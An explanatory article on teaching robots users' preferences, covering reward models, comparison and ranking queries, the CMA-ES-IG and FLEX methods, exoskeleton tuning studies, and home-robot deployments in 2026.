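# Preference alignment of robots deployed at scale: how ordinary users can teach them, and where that falls short

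## What does it mean for a robot to follow its user's preferences?

Preference alignment in robotics means getting a robot to carry out a task the way the person it serves wants. This differs from competence, since a robot can finish every chore without breaking anything and still do each one in a way its owner dislikes. Researchers study how robots can learn these preferences from ordinary users, meaning people who live or work with a robot and have no training in robotics or programming. They also study how one maker can serve many users with different preferences.

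Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee from the kitchen to the sofa, and a low table with an open laptop on it is in between. Ines wants her coffee hot and would like the robot to come straight across. Paul owns the laptop and would rather wait a little and have the cup pass well clear of it. The coffee arrives either way, but they disagree about how the robot should bring it. *Preference* here means what a person wants about how the robot does a task, as distinct from whether the robot completes it.

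This affects how one tests a robot. A common measure is task success, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task, regardless of how it did so. A robot that always takes the short way can score 100 percent in Paul's living room and still annoy him every time. Preference satisfaction is a separate score for how far the robot met the stated preference. It counts only successful trials, because the manner of delivery matters little if the robot dropped the cup. The line between the two measures is somewhat unclear. Lukewarm coffee is a matter of manner to Paul but arguably a failed delivery to Ines, so where an experimenter draws the line affects both scores.

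### Putting numbers on a preference

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states (where the arm, the cup and the furniture were at each moment) and actions (what the motors did) in one complete run of the robot. A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as how long it took or how close the cup came to the laptop. A *reward function* scores trajectories, with higher scores for those the person likes better. A *policy* is the program that chooses the robot's next action based on its sensor readings.

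People new to the subject often confuse the reward function, which scores a robot's behaviour, with the policy, which produces it. To turn a reward function into behaviour, engineers either have a planner search for a high-scoring trajectory or use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in simulation, and shifts towards those that raise the score.

The simplest reward function in wide use is a weighted sum of features:

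R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. A weight's sign shows whether the person wants more or less of that feature, and its size shows how much they care. Ines and Paul can share the same Φ and differ only in w.

Let φ₁ be the time in seconds and φ₂ the closest distance between the cup and the laptop, in units of 10 centimetres. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes 10 centimetres from the laptop. A detour takes 18 seconds and stays at least 60 centimetres away. Suppose Ines's weights are −1 for time and 0.5 for distance, and Paul's are −0.5 for time and 2 for distance.

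| Route | Time (φ₁) | Distance (φ₂) | Ines's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1 | −9.5 | −3 |
| Detour | 18 | 6 | −15 | 3 |

Ines's score for the direct route is −1 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = −9.5, and the other entries follow in the same way. By these scores, Ines prefers the direct route and Paul prefers the detour. Only the difference between two scores for the same person is meaningful, so Paul is not necessarily happier than Ines just because his best score is 3 and hers is −9.5.

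The weights capture how much extra time each user will accept for more clearance. Ines will wait up to half a second for each further 10 centimetres, and Paul will wait up to four seconds. The detour adds 8 seconds and 50 centimetres of clearance, or 1.6 seconds per 10 centimetres, so Paul would prefer to take it and Ines would not.

A weighted sum describes a person's preferences only crudely. Each extra 10 centimetres of distance from the keyboard counts the same whether the cup is about to brush against it or is already across the room. And if Paul also minds wet wheels on the rug, no choice of weights can express that, because the rug is not on the list of features. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's summary of his group's research at the University of Southern California, describes extensions to neural networks and other nonlinear functions. A weighted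 sum takes far less data to learn, because it has only a handful of numbers to estimate.

A robot can't observe w directly, so it has to infer it from what the person does, and its designers have to assume something about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. They usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that people tend to pick the better option but err more often when the options are close. Ines will nearly always choose the direct route over the detour, but her choice between two routes half a second apart will be close to random. Under this assumption, a learning program can treat each choice as evidence and weigh it against all her other choices, so one careless answer does not permanently fix the robot's behaviour.

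The assumption allows people to be inconsistent, but it requires their mistakes to be random. If the camera angle makes every route look farther from the laptop than it is, Paul will err in the same direction each time, and more answers will only increase the program's confidence in a wrong weight. For this reason, Bıyık's group has also worked with models from behavioural economics that include human biases in how people choose.

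### Why the factory cannot settle it

A manufacturer could ship one default for everybody, such as the average of users' weights. For Ines and Paul, that average is −0.75 for time and 1.25 for distance. The detour then narrowly beats the direct route, −6 to −6.25, so Ines still gets her coffee slowly. Surveying a million more customers would make the average more exact but wouldn't help her.

A menu of settings is a better answer, and for simple machines it may be all that people need. But the manufacturer has to think of each setting in advance. Ten switches for one chore are manageable, but they can miss a wish that depends on a particular household's rug or on a grandmother who sleeps after lunch. Bıyık points out that people's preferences also change as they interact with the world and with the system itself, so even a perfect questionnaire on the day of delivery would go out of date.

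To write the reward function himself, Paul would have to define his features in terms that the sensors can measure, choose units and weights, and then work out which behaviour those weights favour. His weights above rank the two routes exactly as he does, but they also favour a third route that he would not want. On this route, the robot creeps around the edge of the room, takes 40 seconds and never comes within 2 metres of the laptop. It scores −0.5 × 40 + 2 × 20 = 20, while the detour that he was content with scores 3. A planner looking for the highest score will choose the long route, and Paul's coffee will be cold when it arrives, even though the robot did exactly what he wrote. Professional engineers make this kind of mistake too, even with simulators and colleagues to help them catch it.

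The other established way to tell a robot what to do is to show it. A *demonstration* is an example of a person performing the task by hand, by remote control or by guiding the robot's arm. Many of the newest general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers first train the network on a very large collection of robot data. Bıyık gives the example of Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. Engineers then adapt the network to a new task or place with further demonstrations. According to Bıyık, reliable performance takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's body from a distance.

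If one demonstration takes two minutes, including the time to put the cup back, a household would need ten hours to give 300 of them. That would teach the robot one chore, done one way, and only if the person at the controls is good at it. The next chore would take another ten hours. Paul might put up with this for a robot that he depends on to eat or dress, but he will not do it for coffee.

Researchers have therefore turned to kinds of feedback that are easier to give. In a *comparison*, the robot shows the user two or more trajectories and asks which they prefer. Bıyık notes that people often find it easier to pick one of two trajectories than to move a robot's arm through the task. He also notes that each answer carries little information, so a robot may need more rounds of questions than it would have needed demonstrations, and that many rounds is impractical for a person at home. Much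 of the research on comparisons is aimed at getting more information from each answer.

### Where the idea came from

The modern version of learning a reward from human choices dates to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Comparisons suit this task because most people can tell which of two backflips looks better, even though it is hard to write a formula for a good one.

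Nine hundred questions is still a lot to ask about one trick. In 2021 Lee, Smith and Abbeel presented PEBBLE, a successor that needs fewer answers. The simulated robot first explores by itself with no reward, so that the earliest clips show varied behaviour and comparing them is informative. Each time the learned reward changes, the program also rescores its stored experience, whereas earlier methods of this kind made less use of old data. Both teams worked in simulation, where a fall does no damage and a robot can practise for the equivalent of weeks between questions. A robot in a kitchen has neither advantage. Learning a reward from human comparisons has also spread well beyond robotics. Under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, it became a standard technique for fitting large language models to what people want.

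### Robots in homes at the end of 2026

Vacuum cleaners are the robots that households own in large numbers. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, and manufacturers now sell millions of robot vacuums a year. Owners typically adjust them through a phone app, where they can choose rooms, hours and suction strength and mark areas for the robot to avoid. These options form a menu of the kind described above.

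Figures for robots with arms need more care because they mix up orders, deliveries and robots in working use. NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X, is the clearest case. 1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 for early access or $499 a month for a later delivery (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, reported that customers had booked 10,000 robots in five days, the company's whole production capacity for the following year. That figure counts orders, not robots in homes. According to the same announcement, the robots then leaving the line were going mainly to 1X's own staff, for development and for tests in homes, and the first customers would still get theirs in 2026, as promised. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, was still calling NEO "upcoming".

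Tesla's Optimus humanoid is further off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported in October that Elon Musk now aims to deliver it to customers in late 2027 and cites hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits by its robots instead of the robots themselves. It publicly introduced the service at the end of July 2026, at $30 an hour. The pilot was open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that the robots had cleaned more than 50 homes about a month in. In September a robot could work for only one hour at a time; by December customers could book visits of up to three hours, and Tau's website listed Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area, according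 to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

Other home deployments are small too. Weave Robotics had placed seven of its Isaac robots around San Francisco by March 2026, according to the BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots*. Isaac stands in one spot and folds laundry, taking about 90 seconds per T-shirt. In Beijing, the household-help platform 58.com and the robotics company X Square charge 149 yuan ($22) for three hours of cleaning by a person and a wheeled, two-clawed robot. One cleaner said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes such services as largely a way for companies to gather data, and a novelty for curious customers.

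Worldwide totals for humanoids are much larger, but they are a poor guide to how many are in homes. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research, as relayed by HumanoidMegaHub, put shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 at more than 38,000, and attributed most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, but that the number doing any work was only in the low thousands and buyers had acquired most of the rest for entertainment. This is one founder's guess, though it is consistent with the home figures.

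A trained operator drives each Tau robot from a central location, seeing the home through the robot's cameras, and decides when to hand a task over to the software and when to take it back. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own, but that vacuuming already works "pretty well". Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist with 40 years in the field, told the same reporter that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that available reporting does not establish how much of each job the robot completes autonomously or how often an operator steps in.

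The evidence for NEO is older. Fortune (2025) recounted that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in October 2025. That was more than a year ago, and robot software has changed since. But in spring 2026, the technology site Notebookcheck found that 1X had still not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

If Paul asks a robot to keep well away from his laptop and a remote operator makes it do so, his satisfaction shows that the operator understood him. It isn't evidence that a robot can learn a preference. Remote operation also shapes what the robots learn later. Min found in Tau's privacy policy that the company records its cleaning sessions continuously, trains its models on the footage, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. When an operator controls the robot, the footage shows how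 that operator wipes a counter, and it includes the customer's own way of doing it only if the customer said something and the operator complied.

So far, owners can teach these robots only a modest amount directly. NEO's owners will be able to give it a list of chores, set a time for them and call on it by voice. 1X also advertises a memory, but presents it as a conversational feature that lets NEO recall earlier exchanges and adapt its responses. The Robot Report, a trade publication, adds that owners can declare parts of the home off limits and have the robot blur people's faces. For a chore that NEO cannot do, the owner books a "1X Expert", a company employee who teaches the robot by guiding it through the chore remotely. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that users can also teach NEO themselves with a virtual-reality headset and controllers.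 1X's launch announcement mentions only the expert, and even if eWeek is right, this is again teleoperated demonstration, which takes time and skill.

Tau's customers choose how long the robots stay and how often they come. The company also says its robots adapt to individual preferences. Humanoid.guide repeats this claim from a Scripps News report, which did not independently evaluate Tau's claims about performance.

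These settings barely address what Ines and Paul disagree about. A schedule sets when the robot works, and a chore list sets which tasks it does. An off-limits zone comes closest to expressing a preference about how it does them. Paul could draw one around the low table, but the robot would then stay away whether it was carrying a full cup or an empty one, and it would never wipe the table.

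## How does a robot learn what someone wants from their choices?

Paul's answers to comparisons can show how much extra time he will accept for more clearance, which an off-limits zone can't express. To combine those answers, a learning program needs a rule that links a person's weights to the choices they make.

### From one answer to a set of weights

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the noisily rational assumption a precise form. When a user with weights w compares trajectories A and B, the probability that they pick A is

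P(A | w) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

where R is the weighted sum of features, w · Φ. Two equal scores give 50 percent. By Ines's weights the direct route beats the detour by 5.5 points, so she would choose it 99.6 percent of the time. Between two routes that differ only by half a second, she would choose the faster one 62 percent of the time.

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the robot cannot learn that constant from any number of answers. Doubling all of Ines's weights would not change her ranking of the routes, but it would make her choices more consistent, so the size of the weights now also reflects how reliably she answers.

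The learning program has to work in the other direction, from choices to weights. It does so with Bayes' rule:

P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The program starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a user with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot's maker expects only two kinds of user, in equal numbers. Each route has a score for speed and a score for clearance, where higher means more. Hurried users care only about speed, so their weights are (1, 0), while careful users care only about clearance, so theirs are (0, 1). The robot offers Paul a fast route with features (2, 0) and a roundabout one with features (0, 2).

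A careful user scores these routes 0 and 2, so he picks the roundabout one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. A hurried user picks it by mistake with probability 0.12. If Paul picks the roundabout route, the probability that he is careful rises from 50 percent to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 88 percent. If he gives the same answer again, it rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 98 percent. A mistake on a third question would bring it back to 88 percent. This assumes Paul's mistakes are random.

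A real user's weights can take any value, so the program usually keeps a sample of candidate weights. After each answer, it draws a new sample in which weights that explain the user's answers well appear more often.

A robot needs a minimum number of answers to identify a user's preferences, however well it chooses its questions. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose a user may attach any of four levels of importance to each of five features. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible preferences. If all are equally likely, telling them apart takes at least ten answers, because 1,024 must be halved ten times to reach 1.

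Ten answers are enough only if the user never errs and every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. The first question Paul answered yielded 0.47 bits on average, because users of either kind pick the wrong route 12 percent of the time. At that rate, getting ten bits would take more than twenty answers, even if he never got tired.

### Choosing the question

A robot that picks its pairs at random will waste many of them. One popular alternative was *volume removal*, in which the program picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this method gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical trajectories, although the answer carries no information. The score depends only on how evenly the answers are predicted to split, and identical trajectories are equally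 likely to be chosen.

In practice, the method worked as well as it did because the search usually got stuck on some other question before reaching that one. But the options it offered were often nearly alike. The paper's example is a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

They proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain* instead:

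information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program had the user's exact weights, because the user finds it hard to tell which option is better. Subtracting the second term favours questions that the program can't predict and the user can answer easily.

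For the hurried and careful users above, four possible questions compare as follows, with all figures in bits.

| Options (speed, clearance) | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to the user's inconsistency | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

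Volume removal would rate the first three questions equally, even though the second is almost worthless. The last question is easy but useless, because hurried and careful users would answer it the same way.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve taught a Fetch, a real one-armed robot on wheels. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated ones. But before starting, participants had ranked the features by importance to help them answer consistently, which people are unlikely to do at home. Bıyık reports a tenfold overall improvement in data efficiency over the methods of the time.

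The same measure can help a robot choose between kinds of feedback. In simulated grid worlds, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. A household might do well to show the robot a chore once and then answer its questions.

Sometimes Paul will have no preference between two routes, and forcing him to choose only adds noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore extended the formula with an "about equal" answer:

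P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

Here δ is the smallest difference in score that the user can perceive. With δ = 1, a user who scores both options the same says "about equal" 46 percent of the time, and a user who scores them 2 points apart says so 22 percent of the time. The robot can therefore learn from this answer too. Suppose the example also includes a third kind of user, who cares about speed and clearance equally, and all three kinds are equally likely. If Paul then says "about equal" to the first question, the probability that he is the third kind rises from a third to about a half.

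In simulation, this option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. A choice of three answers can also carry up to 1.58 bits of information, more than a choice of two. Bıyık's group has since tried other ways to learn more from each question, such as letting users show how strongly they prefer an option or asking whether they want more or less of a particular feature.

Every question also takes some of the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the information gain, and the robot stops asking when even the best question would gain less than the penalty. Paul's first question gained 0.47 bits. Asking it again gains 0.21 bits after one careful answer and 0.04 after two. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, the robot stops after the second answer, at 98 percent confidence. They proved that this rule is optimal for a given penalty, but someone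 still has to decide how many bits to subtract for Paul's time.

### Ranking several options

A robot can also show three or more trajectories and ask the user to put them in order. The standard model for this is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. For three trajectories:

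P(A, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] × exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))]

With only two trajectories, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Paul's first question could also include a middle route with features (1, 1). If he then ranks the roundabout route first, the middle one second and the fast one last, the probability that he is careful rises from 50 to 95 percent. A single comparison raises it to 88 percent.

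Three options can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking carries up to 2.6 bits of information. The robot would need at least four rankings to tell 1,024 preferences apart. Paul would have to watch 12 trajectories to give four rankings, compared with 20 for ten pairwise comparisons. The model assumes that adding a third option never changes how a person feels about the other two, which may not hold. For example, a very slow third route could make the detour look reasonable.

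### Why good questions can look like no progress

A robot that asks the most informative questions may seem to its user to be learning nothing. A question scores as more informative when the robot expects the user to like the options equally, because the robot then can't predict the answer. As the estimated weights get closer to the true ones, the user does like the options about equally. A question also scores higher the more its options differ from each other, and this pushes them towards mediocrity, although in principle they could all be equally good.

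*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this with geometry. It represents each trajectory as a point in a ball of radius 1, and the user's weights as an arrow from the centre to the north pole. A trajectory's score is its height, from −1 at the south pole to 1 at the north pole. Trajectories with equal scores lie on the same horizontal slice, and the widest slice is at the equator, where every score is 0. Two trajectories there can be 2 units apart, while two at a height of 0.8 can be at most 1.2 apart. A program that selects for equal scores and large differences will therefore keep choosing from the equator.

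After thirty answers, the program may have an excellent estimate of Paul's weights and still be showing him routes no better than the first ones. It could plan him a very good route at any time, but he sees only the routes in the questions, so he may well decide he is wasting his time.

### CMA-ES-IG: questions that improve as the robot learns

Dennler and colleagues designed an algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, whose options get visibly better over time. It builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general search method that needs only a ranking of candidates and no numerical scores. CMA-ES draws its candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of points and moves the cloud towards the ones that rank highly. When a person does the ranking, the drawback is that many candidates fall close to the centre of the cloud and look alike, so people make mistakes. CMA-ES-IG adds a step that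 spreads them out. Each round goes like this:

1. The program samples many points from the cloud. Each point is a list of trajectory features.
2. It groups the points into as many clusters as there are options to show, and takes the centre of each cluster as an option. These centres tend to be further apart than points drawn at random.
3. The user watches the corresponding trajectories and ranks them.
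4. The program moves the cloud towards the options that ranked highly and stretches it in the directions that have brought improvement. It also updates its estimate of the user's weights, using Bayes' rule and the Plackett-Luce model.

The "IG" stands for information gain, though the program never calculates the information gain of a question. Instead, it uses clustering, which takes less computation, in place of the part of the measure that favours distinct options. It replaces the part that favours equal scores with a bias towards the user's favourites.

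Dennler and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. For each method and number of features, 100 users each gave 30 rankings of four options. *Alignment* measures how closely the estimated weights point in the same direction as the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The figures below are averages over the 30 rounds, along with the time each method took to produce one question.

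| Number of features | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Alignment, CMA-ES | Alignment, information gain | Time, CMA-ES-IG | Time, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.1 ms | 418 ms |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.9 ms | 805 ms |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 4.4 ms | 2,287 ms |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 5.3 ms | 6,256 ms |

With four or eight features, information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG, and plain CMA-ES was also more accurate than CMA-ES-IG at eight. With 16 or more, CMA-ES-IG was clearly more accurate than information gain, and at 32 it was more accurate than both other methods. The time saved matters less than the ratios suggest. Nobody will notice a 0.4-second wait between videos, though a six-second wait before every question would get annoying.

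The methods differed most in the quality of the options they showed, measured as the average score the simulated user would give them. CMA-ES-IG's average fell from 0.82 with four features to 0.53 with 32, and plain CMA-ES was somewhat lower throughout. Information gain averaged 0.00 every time, as expected from the geometry. This score only rates the options a user has to look at, so a method can score badly and still learn well.

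The researchers also simulated four more realistic tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face, and designing its voice. Information gain was slightly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG on all four. They report that the gap was never more than 0.03, but the voice task leaves some doubt about this. For that task, their main results give alignments of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, while an appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94.

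### Fourteen people and two robots

Unlike simulated users, people don't follow the choice model exactly, so Dennler and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of 14 university students. The participants were six women, five men and three nonbinary people, aged 19 to 32, and each received a $10 gift card.

The participants taught two robots. A JACO, a robot arm made by Kinova, handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon in different ways. Blossom, a small table-top robot that communicates by moving its head, performed gestures meant to look happy, sad or angry. The researchers prepared 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures in advance, and a neural network reduced each handover to four features and each gesture to six.

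Each participant used all three methods with both robots. The order of the methods was random, and participants weren't told the methods' names. In each round they watched three trajectories and dragged them into order on a screen. A handover lasted nine seconds and a gesture five. Participants could keep one trajectory in a "Favorite" box, which the researchers added after pilot participants asked for a way to look back. They could also press a button at any time to see the behaviour the program currently predicted they would like best.

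After each trial, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After each robot, they ranked the three methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Adaptation | Ease of use | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG more adaptive than information gain (p = 0.009) and plain CMA-ES (p = 0.033). They also found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain. In the final rankings, it beat both by a wide margin. The absolute ratings are hard to interpret because the main text describes a scale from 0 to 8 and the appendix one from 1 to 7, but this doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

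The researchers had to pool the results for the two robots because there were so few participants, so the study can't show whether the advantage holds for handovers and gestures separately. It also measured only people's impressions. Participants never compared the final behaviours from the three methods, so it's unclear whether CMA-ES-IG gave them handovers they liked better. The study used four and six features, a range where information gain had learned more accurately in simulation, so participants may have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. That could still be the right choice for a home robot if people would otherwise give up after five questions.

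The method also needs a library of varied behaviours that already work. The researchers had to generate 1,000 ways of handing over a spoon before participants could choose among them, and Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that such collections are often difficult and expensive to produce.

### Exoskeletons

Some of the most demanding tests of learning from comparisons have been on exoskeletons, powered frames that people wear on their legs. Wearers physically feel each option, and there is no accepted formula for comfort.

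Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton that walks for its wearer. They argue that walking in an exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that people can compare two gaits more easily and reliably than they can score either one. Their program could tune only one or two settings at a time because it kept an estimate for every combination. Six settings with ten values each would give a million combinations.

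In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the group's next version avoids this by searching, in each round, along a single random line through the best gait found so far. Six able-bodied people used it to tune six settings, including the length, width and duration of their steps. They compared each gait with the one before, and could say that they had no preference or suggest a change, such as a longer step. Most wearers' choices fitted a measure of stability in motion, but one wearer's fitted measures of static stability, so a gait designed for the majority might have suited that person badly.

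*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) applied the weighted sum and choice formula described above to a lighter device that assists the hips during walking. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons on a treadmill, walking for 20 seconds per option, so the trials took about nine minutes. The program estimated weights for six features, such as how strongly the motors push and when in the stride the push peaks. Twelve answers carry at most 12 bits, or two per weight, so they can sort each weight into at most four levels.

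The researchers then tested each person's preferred setting against altered versions of it. Most people kept choosing the original, but four of the eight did not consistently do so when the alteration affected the *rise time*, the time the push takes to build up. Ramella and colleagues infer that people are less sensitive to rise time when the peak comes at the right moment. The program may also not have learned that part of the preference well. A weighted sum can express "earlier is better" or "later is better", but it can't express a preference for a moment in between. The researchers list this linear form among the study's limitations.

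A more flexible model can represent a best value in the middle of the range. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar combinations of settings feel similar and estimates how much the wearer likes each one, with a margin of error. Five able-bodied people tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 comparisons. If a wearer was indifferent, the program recorded one vote for each option. This did not change the estimates but reduced the uncertainty about that pair, so the program usually moved on to a different one. A session took about 20 minutes, including a final test in which wearers chose their tuned combination over a random one 90.7 percent of the time.

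That figure is encouraging, but a random setting is fairly easy to beat. Wearers made more mistakes when the random setting resembled the tuned one, and Ramella and colleagues used altered versions that are closer to that harder case.

People may not need the questions at all. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a thumbstick and let them adjust four timings of the exoskeleton's assistance as they walked. The participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and typically tried about 30. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5 percent of a stride. Shifting a person's timings by up to 8 percent made no significant difference to the energy they used, so people were probably choosing by comfort as well as effort.

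This was about half as long as Liu and colleagues' sessions, but there were two fewer settings to tune and no final test of the result. Knobs may be the better design for a device with a few settings that people can feel one at a time. Comparisons have a clearer advantage when there are many settings, or when the features have no names, like those the neural network extracted from JACO's handovers.

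Most of these wearers were young and healthy, and people who depend on such devices may be harder to satisfy. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one prosthesis user who completed a full round of tuning for comfort, judging each setting as better or worse than the last. The participant then tried the tuned setting, a generic setting and the starting setting, and liked the starting setting best. This is a single case, but including the starting setting in the final comparison takes very little extra effort.

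## What can a person teach a robot in plain words?

When Paul picks the detour over the direct route, the robot learns which he prefers but not why. The detour kept the cup away from the laptop, but it also stayed off the rug and took longer. More comparisons can separate these explanations if the laptop, the rug and the time are all on the robot's list of features. If Paul says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", he names the feature that matters and hints at the reason, which is that coffee ruins electronics.

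Choices only adjust the weights on a fixed list of features. A sentence can change the list itself.

### From a sentence to a list of features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a method called FLEX that edits the list in response to a user's corrections. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and, after an earlier misunderstanding, it tracks only its distance from a wooden bowl. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX gives this sentence to a large language model, along with a written description of the task and the scene, and makes up to three edits:

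1. ADD. The language model judges whether the current features already cover the correction. Here they don't, so it names a new feature, distance to the laptop, and writes a short piece of code to compute it.
2. GENERALIZE. The model states the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronics from spills, and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices, which also covers phones and calculators.
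3. MASK. The model goes through the features one at a time and judges whether the robot needs each of them. The bowl has nothing to do with the correction, so FLEX drops it.

ADD comes first so the other two steps can work on the new feature, and MASK comes last so it evaluates every feature in its final form.

FLEX then relearns the weights from demonstrations. It treats each one as a noisily rational choice of a single trajectory from all the possible ones:

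P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ))

This is the rule for comparisons with far more options. If the demonstrated paths stay far from the laptop, the program learns a large penalty for passing close to electronics.

The code for a feature also affects the result. In an example the researchers give the language model, a distance feature counts only how far the arm intrudes into a 40-centimetre margin around an object, and for how long. Distance beyond the margin makes no difference, so with a feature like this, Paul's robot would have no reason to let his coffee go cold by creeping around the edge of the room.

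FLEX takes the features from words and their weights from demonstrations, so it doesn't use a sentence like "stay even further away from the laptop", which is about the weight of a feature already on the list. Paul also can't teach the robot by talking alone, because somebody has to supply demonstrations.

### Testing the three edits

FLEX builds on ALGAE, a method that can only add features (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*). ALGAE compares a person's demonstration with the robot's best attempt. A language model names the feature that best explains the difference, the program relearns the weights, and the cycle repeats until the attempt is close enough to the demonstration.

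In one simulated test, the robot learned to keep a coffee cup from passing over a laptop and was then tested with the laptop in a new position. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 is the best, ALGAE scored 0.93, while a program that learned directly from raw positions scored 0.38. When the robot had to keep its distance from a person instead, ALGAE scored only 0.53, the same as a language model that proposed features and weights without seeing any demonstration.

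A method that only adds features will also add some that don't matter. Each one adds a weight to estimate and may fit the demonstrations by accident.

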